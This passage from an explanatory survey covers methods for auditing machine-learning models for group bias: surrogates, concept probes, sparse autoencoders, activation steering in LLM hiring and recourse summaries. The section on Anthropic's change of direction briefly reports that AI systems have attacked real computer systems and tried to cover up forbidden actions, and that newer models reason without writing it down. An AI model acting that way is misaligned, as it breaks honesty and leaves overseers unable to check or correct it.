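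When the outputs are numbers, researchers measure fidelity by the size of the surrogate's errors or by *R*², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. They usually measure fidelity on a sample of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with the much stricter requirement that a surrogate match the model on every possible input.

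### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. CART, a standard training algorithm, chooses each question using the training cases that reach that point. Few cases reach the deeper parts of the tree, so the later questions often reflect accidents of the sample. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid this by getting the black box to label as many new inputs as they need:

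1. Fit a probability distribution to the training inputs.
2. For a leaf that might be split, draw *n* new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to it, and run the black box on them.
3. Find the question that best separates the black box's outputs.
4. Split the leaf where this brings the largest gain, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

To measure the gain, let *C* be the conditions leading to a leaf and *f* the black box. The leaf's impurity is

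*H*(*C*) = (1 − Σᵧ P(*f*(*x*) = *y* given *C*)²) · P(*C*).

The part in brackets is the chance that two random inputs from the leaf get different outputs. The gain from a question is the leaf's impurity minus the total impurity of the two new leaves.

In the loan model, asking about job history gains 9/32, while asking about income or the district gains only 1/32. The best one-question tree therefore approves applicants with a steady job and refuses everyone else. It has a fidelity of 7/8 and does not use the district. It is wrong only for the applicant outside the district with a high income and no steady job, which is the case that causes the gap in approvals.

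Adding a second question to the tree does not raise its fidelity. Among applicants without a steady job, income and district are equally good questions, so a two-question tree may or may not use the district. With a third question, the tree matches the model exactly.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as *n* grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that no two questions tie, so it doesn't apply to the loan model. It also doesn't guarantee that the tree matches the black box well, since a small tree may be unable to.

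In practice, the new inputs helped the extracted trees achieve higher fidelity than CART's in all 12 comparisons on a range of further tasks. Bastani and colleagues also extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk, drawing 20,000 inputs for each split. On average, two of these trees had the same question at 67% of corresponding positions, compared with 25% for an older method that also generates new inputs. This is a large improvement, but an auditor who runs the method twice could still get different questions at about a third of the positions.

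The diabetes model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. It was trained on the records of one healthcare provider. In the extracted tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk if they had any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients were more likely to have recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. A hospital that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care might therefore withdraw that care from patients who were benefiting from it.

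This effect did not show up in global importance scores because it applies only to one subgroup. Abdominal pain, one of the diagnoses, had a correlation with high risk of 0.008 across all patients but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important features. The researchers confirmed that the effect was present in both the forest and the data, so it was not an artefact of the surrogate.

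They also tested whether 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could read the trees. For one question, the students had to identify which parts of the explanation applied to a certain group of patients. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with a rule list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

### Additive models and the COMPAS audit

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

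score = *h*₀ + Σᵢ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

The optional last sum covers interactions between pairs of features. Subtracting one additive model's curves from another's shows where the two models differ. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) use this comparison to audit risk-scoring models that they cannot query. They need only a data set of people's features, risk scores and later outcomes.

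Distill-and-Compare trains two additive models on data about the same people. The mimic model predicts the black box's score, and the outcome model predicts the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If necessary, it first rescales the scores so that the two models are comparable. Where the mimic model's curve for a feature is higher than the outcome model's, the black box assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

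Tan and colleagues first checked the method on scores they already knew something about. It recovered the three weights of a simple published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. The data for a Chicago police score contained 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

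They then audited COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use, with the data that ProPublica had obtained from Broward County.

| Feature | COMPAS compared with recorded outcomes |
|---|---|
| Prior offences | Close agreement |
| Age | Agreement from 20 to 70, too little risk at 18 and 19, and some disagreement above 70 |
| Race | Too much risk for African Americans, too little for white people |
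| Gender | Too much risk for women, too little for men |

The mimic was not very faithful, however. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and random forests did no better, so the simplicity of additive models was not the problem. Some age groups were also small, with only 3% of people aged 18 to 20 and 0.5% over 70.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether the data lacked important features. If COMPAS uses a feature that helps predict reoffending but is missing from the data, both models should tend to make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. Adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the mimic's error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

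These missing features weaken the finding about race. If they correlate with race, the mimic's race curve will partly reflect their effects, which is Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis. The audit therefore cannot show that COMPAS uses race. Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic because a model can learn a racial bias through other features even if race is not one of its inputs. They add that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination. If the police arrest African Americans more readily for the same conduct, comparing COMPAS with arrests will understate its bias.

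In the loan model, the best additive fit without interactions is 2 + 2·*I* + 2·*H* − 2·*P*, the same formula that LIME gives with equal weights. With the lender's threshold of 3, it reproduces seven of the eight decisions. It wrongly refuses the applicant with a low income and a steady job who lives in the district, giving them 2 points instead of 3. Adding an interaction between income and district makes the surrogate exact.

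### Rules within subgroups

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, introduced a surrogate called MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which is designed to show how a model treats different groups. It is a two-level decision set, in which outer conditions define subgroups and inner rules describe the decisions within each one. For the loan model, one such set is:

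- **Inside the district:** approve if the applicant has a steady job, and refuse otherwise.
- **Outside the district:** approve if the applicant has a high income. If not, approve with a steady job and refuse without one.

This set has a fidelity of 8/8, and it shows that income matters only outside the district.

MUSE builds its rules from a list of candidate conditions. A rule consists of an outer condition, an inner condition and a decision. The algorithm looks for the set of rules with the highest weighted sum of five rewards:

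1. using few conditions in total
2. using different features in the outer and inner conditions
3. having few cases that satisfy more than one rule
4. having many cases that satisfy at least one rule
5. having few cases where a rule's decision differs from the model's

It also caps the number of rules (20 in the experiments), the number of conditions in each rule (7), and the number of subgroups (5). The loan set has five rules and 12 conditions, counting the outer condition once per rule. Its rules do not overlap, and they cover all eight types of applicant without error.

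A set that splits applicants by income instead would do equally well on all these measures. Under its rules, only a steady job matters for low earners, while high earners can qualify with either a steady job or an address outside the district. This set is also exact, but it makes applicants inside and outside the district harder to compare. MUSE therefore lets the user choose the features for the outer conditions, so an auditor worried about the district can ask for a split by district.

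Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees about a fifth of the highest possible total reward. This guarantee means little in practice because four of the five rewards start at their maximum and fall as rules are added, so even an empty set gets nearly the full total under ordinary weights. A more important limit for audits is that a candidate condition in the experiments had to hold for at least 1% of the cases, so MUSE could not identify a smaller subgroup.

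Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on a neural network that diagnosed depression, using the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE reached about 80% fidelity with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. People who used its explanations answered 94.5% of questions about the model correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other rule-based methods. When the outer conditions used the features in the question, accuracy rose to 98.3% and the average time per question fell from 160 to 78 seconds. However, the study marked answers against the explanation rather than the network, so it measured how well people read the rules, not whether they understood the network correctly. The same two-level form can also describe the recourse open to different groups.

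### Why high fidelity can hide a bias

The three surrogates for the loan model give very different pictures of the district:

| Surrogate | Overall fidelity | Fidelity outside | Fidelity inside | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-question tree | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive model without interactions | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| Two-level decision set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The true gap is 0.25. The first two surrogates have the same overall fidelity, but the tree doesn't show the gap and the additive model shows one twice as large.

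A theorem by Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, explains the difference. Let *B* be the black box's decision and *E* the surrogate's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Since *E* = *B* + (*E* − *B*), averaging over each group and subtracting gives

gap in *E* = gap in *B* + (mean of *E* − *B* outside) − (mean of *E* − *B* inside).

For the one-question tree, this is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0 = 0. A surrogate shows the right gap only if its average error is the same in both groups, counting a wrong approval as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1. Overall fidelity does not measure this. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a surrogate can be wrong about every member and still have a fidelity of 98%.

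Equal fidelity in both groups isn't enough either, because the errors may go in opposite directions. For example, a surrogate might approve anyone with a steady job, and anyone with a high income who lives *inside* the district. It would be right about three of the four types of applicant in each group, yet make the lender appear to favour the district.

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can omit the feature behind a bias. Suppose everyone in the district uses one bank branch and nobody else does. Rules about the branch could then reproduce every decision without mentioning the district. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen when features are correlated. In their example, a bail model uses race and gender, but a set of rules that mentions neither matches 98.2% of its decisions. One remedy they discuss is to put race and gender in the outer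 conditions, so that the user can compare the groups directly.

A surrogate may also miss the behaviour that makes a complex model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates with high fidelity to a neural network can lack its advantage over simpler models. Some surrogates predicted the real outcomes less well than linear models trained directly on the data. If a network gains its advantage by treating a subgroup differently, a surrogate without that advantage may not show the different treatment. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away such differences, and recommends marking the regions where it is unreliable.

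### Gaps in explanation quality between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much fidelity differs between groups in four data sets. The table shows, in percentage points, how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the black box was a neural network.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
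| Passing the bar exam | race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were mostly smaller when the black box was a logistic regression, a simpler model that LIME's linear surrogates can approximate more easily. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the minority. SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because its scores always add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features.

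These figures do not directly measure how much bias the surrogates hide. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but its average signed error differed by only 0.8 points. By the theorem, the surrogates would show nearly the same gap in predictions between the sexes as the original model, even though their explanations were much less reliable for one sex.

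The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Retraining LIME's surrogates with more weight on the cases they got wrong.** This reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets when the black box was a neural network, but not on the reoffending data.
- **Balancing the groups in the data used to train the tree.** This did not help in most cases, and it widened the gap for one model of death in intensive care.
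- **Making the black box itself fairer.** The tree's average gap between racial groups on the bar exam data fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But an auditor cannot use this remedy without replacing the model under audit, and pushing it further made the model predict a pass for over 99% of students.
- **Removing features that carry information about the group.** With ten remaining features, the accuracy gaps on the intensive care data almost disappeared. On the bar exam data, the models were left predicting the same result for everyone.

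Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on such explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps between the accuracy of decisions about men and about women. Their assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task, so the simulation's numbers are only illustrative.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared six local methods on data about credit, student performance and reoffending. Besides fidelity, they measured whether explanations stay the same for slightly altered inputs, whether repeated runs agree, and how many features each explanation uses. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. In the fidelity test that works for any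 model, seven of the 11 significant differences involved neural networks.

Some of these differences may be justified. If a model uses more features for one group than another, a faithful explanation should be longer for that group. Dai and colleagues warn that forcing explanations to be equally short could make them less faithful.

To find out what causes the gaps, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, generated artificial data in which they could vary one condition at a time. They used LIME to explain logistic regressions and neural networks. The largest gap in fidelity between the two groups for a neural network was:

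| Condition | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.63 |
| The training data for one group are unrepresentative | 4.52 |
| One group has few training examples | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a relevant feature | 1.6 |

This helps explain why balancing the groups did so little in the earlier study. The first condition, which income in the loan model illustrates, also matters most to an audit for subgroup bias. Explanations can therefore be least reliable where a model treats groups most differently. Mhasawade and colleagues found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points on real income data with equal numbers of men and women in training. The effect of working hours on income differed between the sexes in these data, but only at a lenient 10% significance threshold. The study did not test any remedies.

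### Surrogates written as code

Language models can now write surrogates as short programs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model chose inputs, ran a clinical model on them and wrote a surrogate from the results. It took a median of 16 minutes and had no access to the clinical model's internals. Its surrogates reached an average *R*² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogate. The gain in fidelity is small, but the speed makes it practical to audit many models. The *R*² covers all the test inputs together, so an auditor would still have to check the surrogate's errors group by group.

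Programs can also reproduce particular mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies wrong answers that people and machines give to puzzles about transforming coloured grids. A language model edits a correct program until it should produce the observed wrong answer, and the researchers run the edited program to check that it does. Different edits could produce the same answer, so a match does not prove that the person or machine made that mistake in reasoning.

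Another approach uses an open language model, whose internals researchers can inspect, as a surrogate for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that two models can make the same predictions while their feature attributions differ. Similar internal mechanisms did not guarantee similar attributions either. The paper advises researchers to check a surrogate at the level they intend to study. An auditor who wants to know which words influenced a closed model therefore should not rely on matching answers alone.

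A surrogate can also replace part of a model. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) writes programs that imitate attention heads, the components of a language model that control which earlier words it draws on. The researchers were able to replace a substantial fraction of the original heads with these programs without much change in the model's behaviour. This is a stricter test than comparing outputs, because the rest of the model has to run on the programs' output.

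## Analysing a model's internal representations

A surrogate copies a model's outputs. Auditors with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers that the units inside a network compute while processing an input. Activations change with the input, but each unit always passes its output to the same later units. Showing that a unit responds to stripes across a large and varied sample of images therefore gives a global explanation of one small part of the network.

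The loan model is a formula, but a network with two hidden units computes it exactly:

*h*₁ = max(0, *I* − *P*),  *h*₂ = *H*,  score = 1 + 4·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂.

The first unit equals 1 for high earners outside the district and 0 for everyone else. The second records job history.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

A concept is a property people can name, such as "striped". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found a way to label the units of image networks with concepts automatically. They merged several image collections into one with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The method takes four steps for each unit:

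1. Run every image through the network and record how strongly the unit responds at each position.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and mark the areas *M* where it does.
3. Compare *M* with the areas *L* that carry a concept's label, using the overlap |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*| across the whole collection.
4. If the best overlap is above 0.04, give the unit that concept as its label.

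This threshold is low, since the overlap between the unit and the concept needs to be only 4% of their combined area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to judge the labels for a network trained to recognise places. Among units that people could interpret, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people in the last convolutional layer, compared with 37% and 82% in the first layer.

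In the loan network, the first unit responds to two of the eight types of applicant. Its overlap is 1/2 with "high income" and 1/2 with "lives outside the district". Only the combined concept, a high earner outside the district, reaches 1. If the list of concepts contains no combinations, the method may label the unit "high income", and an auditor reading that would have no reason to think about the district. Bau and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the list.

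They also tested whether labels should be assigned to single units, since earlier work had suggested that random mixtures of units were just as easy to interpret. They took a layer of 256 units and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. A matching change to the next layer cancels the rotation, so the network's predictions stay the same. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts, so training had made the individual units easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in how much an auditor can learn from their units.

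### Testing one concept across a class

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users supply their own concepts. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), looks for a direction that combines many units:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photos of striped things, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations *a*(*x*) in one layer.
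3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The vector *v* perpendicular to its boundary points towards the concept.
4. For each input *x* in a class, such as each photo of a zebra, compute *S*(*x*) = ∇*g*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*, where *g* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. This directional derivative is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards the concept.
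5. Report the share of the class for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Each *S*(*x*) explains one prediction, and the global TCAV score is the fraction of these local derivatives that are positive, regardless of their size. If a concept slightly raises the class score for nine inputs and sharply lowers it for a tenth, the TCAV score is 0.9. Kim and colleagues note that a different summary could take size into account.

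Even a random set of images produces a vector, so the procedure is repeated, typically 500 times with different random images, and a concept is kept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. With so many runs, however, a small but stable difference from 0.5 can pass.

In the loan network, TCAV gives income the highest possible score, 1, even though income makes no difference for applicants who live inside the district. The vector for the concept "high income" in the hidden layer is (1, 0), because only the first unit carries any information about income. The gradient of the network's score is (4, 2) for every applicant, so *S* is always 4. This derivative measures the effect of raising *h*₁, but a change in income cannot raise *h*₁ for someone who lives inside the district. The concept "lives outside the district"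 has the same vector and therefore the same TCAV score, so TCAV cannot distinguish the two concepts in this layer.

Something similar happens in real networks. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photos contained suits. An auditor who collects photos of women may likewise get a vector that partly represents clothing or hairstyle.

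To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The captions matched the photos to a different degree in each training set. Testing the networks on photos without captions showed how much they relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely followed these results. (Kim and colleagues also used these networks in a user study of saliency maps.)

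They then applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender or race. The race score was strongest in the layers closest to the output. These are global findings about bias, and without TCAV somebody would have had to look through many saliency maps to reach them. The findings do not show how often the bias changed a prediction.

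One test of TCAV used a model that graded an eye disease caused by diabetes from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). TCAV gave a high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher levels, which is consistent with these errors. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1.

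### Finding concepts without a list

Both methods require somebody to think of a concept before testing it, so an auditor who never thinks of the district will not test for it. TCAV makes new tests easy to add, since the user needs only some examples (30 images per concept were enough in one case) and does not have to retrain the network.

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list. Researchers developed this approach because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them again. Given activations *a*, it computes a long list of features *z* and uses them to reconstruct *a*:

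*z* = max(0, *Wa* + *b*),  *â* = *Dz* + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for any given input. People or language models then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

The method produces many features. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* reports tens of millions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. An auditor no longer has to think of the concept in advance, but still has to recognise it among the features. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that unsupervised methods can find concepts that the model relies on but people cannot interpret.

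The features may also leave a lot out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) reports that replacing the activations in one layer of a language model with the best reconstructions then available usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. A bias that depends on the missing part would not appear in any feature.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that moving away from labelling neurons directly was mostly unnecessary. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes the earlier results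 to weak tools and faults in older network designs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function. But the hypothesis fits the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*, and if it holds up, auditors could go back to labelling neurons directly. A pseudonymous writer, testingthewaters (2026), adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the result applies to their closed models.

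### From one prompt to many

Researchers use attribution graphs to study how features work together. These graphs link the features active on one prompt according to how much each contributes to the others and to the output. (The graphs in the section on feature scores linked words and word pieces instead.) Each attribution graph is a local explanation, since another prompt activates other features and a link that matters in one graph may be weak or absent in the next. To claim that a language model uses a certain circuit whenever it assesses a job applicant, a researcher would have to find the same links across many prompts and show that they have the same function each time.

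Averaging over many prompts can produce a general description of a model, but it has the same weakness here as it does for feature scores. The Jacobian lens translates a language model's internal activity into words, using a single linear map for each layer. Each map is an average of local derivatives over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. Their improved version clusters the activations, fits a separate map to each cluster and combines the maps using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. The new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. TCAV instead counts the signs of derivatives, so a single huge derivative cannot dominate the result. For an audit, discarding clusters is risky because a rare group of inputs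 could end up in one of them.

### Describing a classifier in words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, also avoid a fixed list of concepts, but they produce a written report instead of a list of features. Their system describes what an image classifier looks for in each class:

1. A language model fills in the blanks in a description of a picture.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws the picture.
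3. The classifier scores it for the class under study, and an optimiser adjusts the input to the language model so that the next description leads to a higher score.
4. After many rounds, a model that can read images writes captions for 50 of the resulting pictures, and a second copy turns the captions into a report on the classifier's biases.

DEXTER needs the classifier's gradients but no training images, and takes about ten minutes per class. It analysed the five most active internal features for one classifier's "dog sled" class, and none involved a sled.

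The researchers also used DEXTER to repair a classifier of hair colour. The training data contained few blond men, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way was only 47.7% accurate on the worst group. They used the words DEXTER found to sort the training images into groups, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, slightly better than the 90.0% that the same kind of training achieved with the true group labels. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.7%. This is good evidence that the words identified a real weakness, though the repair required the training images.

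The evidence for the written reports is weaker. Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using either balanced data or data in which most of the younger people were men and most of the older ones women. People rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average, but they already knew about the biases in the data. The reports also had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports based on the actual training images. That score would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between reports on different classifiers, since any two reports about age and faces will have a lot in common.

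A report based on ideal inputs can also miss how a model treats a subgroup. The loan model's ideal applicant lives outside the district. This shows that the model favours applicants from outside the district, but it doesn't reveal the fact that income has no effect on the model's decisions about applicants inside it.

### Whether the model uses what it represents

The other main objection is that a network can contain information it never uses. Suppose the loan network has a third hidden unit, *h*₃ = *P*, which records the district but has no effect on the score. A classifier that separates the two groups by the widest possible margin will rely on this unit alone. The vector for "lives in the district" is then (0, 0, 1), and the derivative of the score in that direction is zero for everybody. Finding the district in the activations does not prove that the model uses it. The zero derivative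 does not prove that the model ignores it either, because the model still penalises the district through *h*₁, which the classifier does not use.

Defenders of concept methods can reply that researchers could change a concept and see what happens to the decision, instead of relying on detection. Bjøru and colleagues do this by changing the input. They measure a concept's probability of sufficiency, the chance that introducing the concept would produce an outcome when neither is currently present. In the loan model, assuming the other answers stay fixed, the probability of sufficiency for approval is 1 for a steady job and 1/2 for a high income. For a high income, it is 1 outside the district and 0 inside it, the difference that TCAV missed. For images, the method needs a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and a way to produce a realistic image from them, so its results depend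 on both.

Researchers can also make the change inside the network. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* for language models that decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models real résumés under names that signalled a Black or white, male or female applicant. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate kept the differences small. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial difference rose from 2% to 11% with the same instructions not to discriminate. The reasons the models gave did not mention race or gender.

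To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks did not use a sparse autoencoder. They found a direction for race and another for gender from a separate set of artificial examples:

1. In each layer, average the activations for the two groups and take the difference.
2. Divide each entry by its standard deviation and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find the value *b* halfway between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
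4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move its activations *v* to that midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)·*u*. Do this for both directions, in every layer and at every word.

On the four open models tested, the differences fell to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in every case. The directions came from examples that signalled race and gender openly, but they also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Georgetown's or that of Howard, a historically Black university. In earlier work cited by Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models, and their method did not transfer well to differently worded prompts.

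This result is a better answer to the objection about unused information than a high TCAV score would be. If the models had not used the directions, removing them would have left the interview rates unchanged. But the intervention may remove more than race and gender. In the original two-unit loan network, applying the same procedure to the district sets *h*₁ to 0.25 for everyone. The score becomes 2 + 2·*H*, so income no longer counts and the lender approves exactly the applicants with a steady job. The gap between the two areas disappears, but only because high earners outside the district who lack a steady job lose their loans.

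Karvonen and Marks checked for such damage. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%, though some applicants could still have gained while others lost. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 3.7 points for the worst affected, Gemma-3 12B. The study covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out job descriptions, which a real employer would include.

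### Anthropic's change of direction

The hiring study removed a bias without a full account of how the models worked. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for such an account by splitting networks into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Completely describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better.

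Lindsey also gives practical reasons. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading a model's outputs may therefore catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

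An incomplete account of a model's representations can still be useful in a bias audit, because the auditor usually wants to know whether one characteristic affects one kind of decision. But nobody can promise a full list of what a large model represents, so an auditor cannot use one to rule out biases that no one has thought to test. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the new text-producing tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

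## Summaries of counterfactuals across groups

A lender may approve two groups at the same rate but require refused applicants in one group to change far more to be approved. An auditor can look for such differences by comparing what refused applicants in each group would have to change. Researchers have developed several methods that do this by summarising counterfactuals for whole groups.

### Recourse cost and recourse bias

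A person's recourse cost is the cost of the cheapest change that would turn her refusal into an approval. Let *f* be the model, *A* the set of actions open to a person, and *a*(*x*) the person *x* after taking action *a*. Then

rc(*x*) = min { cost(*a*, *x*) : *a* ∈ *A* and *f*(*a*(*x*)) = approve }.

*Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) measures this cost as distance and averages it over the refused members of a group. In *GLOBE-CE*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) use the term "recourse bias" for a model whose recourse costs are higher for one group than for another.

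In the loan model, suppose that gaining a high income has a cost of 1, gaining a steady job history has a cost of 3, and nobody can move house. Refused applicants outside the district have neither, and could get the loan by gaining a high income, at a cost of 1. Inside the district, income has no effect, so refused applicants need a steady job history, at a cost of 3.

These averages leave out everyone the lender approves. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies a group's average cost by its refusal rate. That gives 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 outside the district and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 inside, so the burden on residents is six times as large, although their average cost is only three times as large. The paper's second measure, social burden, counts only qualified people whom the model refused. It requires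 data on who was qualified, which a lender rarely has for people it turned down.

Recourse bias can also point the opposite way from bias in the decisions. Ley and colleagues built a small decision tree to show this:

| People the tree refuses | Share of their group | What they must gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | a job and property | 2 |
| Men | 10% | healthcare | 1 |
| Women | 10% | a job, property and savings | 3 |
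| Women | 90% | healthcare | 1 |

The tree is biased against women because it applies a savings requirement only to them. But the average recourse cost is 1.9 for men and 1.2 for women, so the recourse bias is against men. Weighting these costs by refusal rates would reverse the result again if the refusal rate for women were more than about 1.6 times the rate for men, because women would then bear the larger total burden.

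### Rules for each subgroup

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, introduced AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), which they describe as the first method for summarising recourse across a population. It adapts the two-level rules of MUSE, with inner rules that pair a person's current situation with a change. A summary of the loan model could be:

- **Inside the district:** if you have no steady job, get one.
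- **Outside the district:** if you have a low income, get a high one.

AReS takes its conditions from combinations of features that are common in the data. It then searches for the set of rules with the highest weighted sum of four rewards:

1. few refused people for whom the recommended change fails (correctness)
2. many refused people to whom some rule applies (coverage)
3. a low total cost for the features that the rules change
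4. small changes, counted in steps such as one income bracket

Limits on the size of the summary keep it readable. In the experiments, these were 20 rules, 7 conditions per rule and 10 subgroups.

Experts find it hard to put a number on the difficulty of changing a feature, so AReS can learn the costs from comparisons between pairs of features. If βᵢ is the cost of feature *i*, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that experts judge *i* harder to change than *j* with probability

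*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)),

and AReS fits the costs to their answers. In the experiments, however, Rawal and Lakkaraju drew these probabilities at random, so the resulting costs do not represent anyone's effort.

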